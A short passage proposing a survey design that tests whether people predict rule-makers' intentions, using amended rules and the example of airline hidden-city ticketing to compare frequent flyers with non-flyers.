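Researchers could test surveys using rules that were later amended. They would show respondents the rule as it stood before the amendment, describe a practice, and ask whether the rule-maker would approve. The practices should include some that the rule-maker banned because it objected to them and others that it knowingly allowed. One of the rule sets in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* covers airline tickets, where a traveller can sometimes save money by booking a longer journey and getting off at the connection. Frequent flyers benefit from this and people who never fly don't, so comparing the two groups would show whether respondents' interests affect their predictions. Researchers could ask half of each group a different question, whether the trick is acceptable. Many frequent flyers might say that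 it is, while predicting correctly that the airline would ban it.
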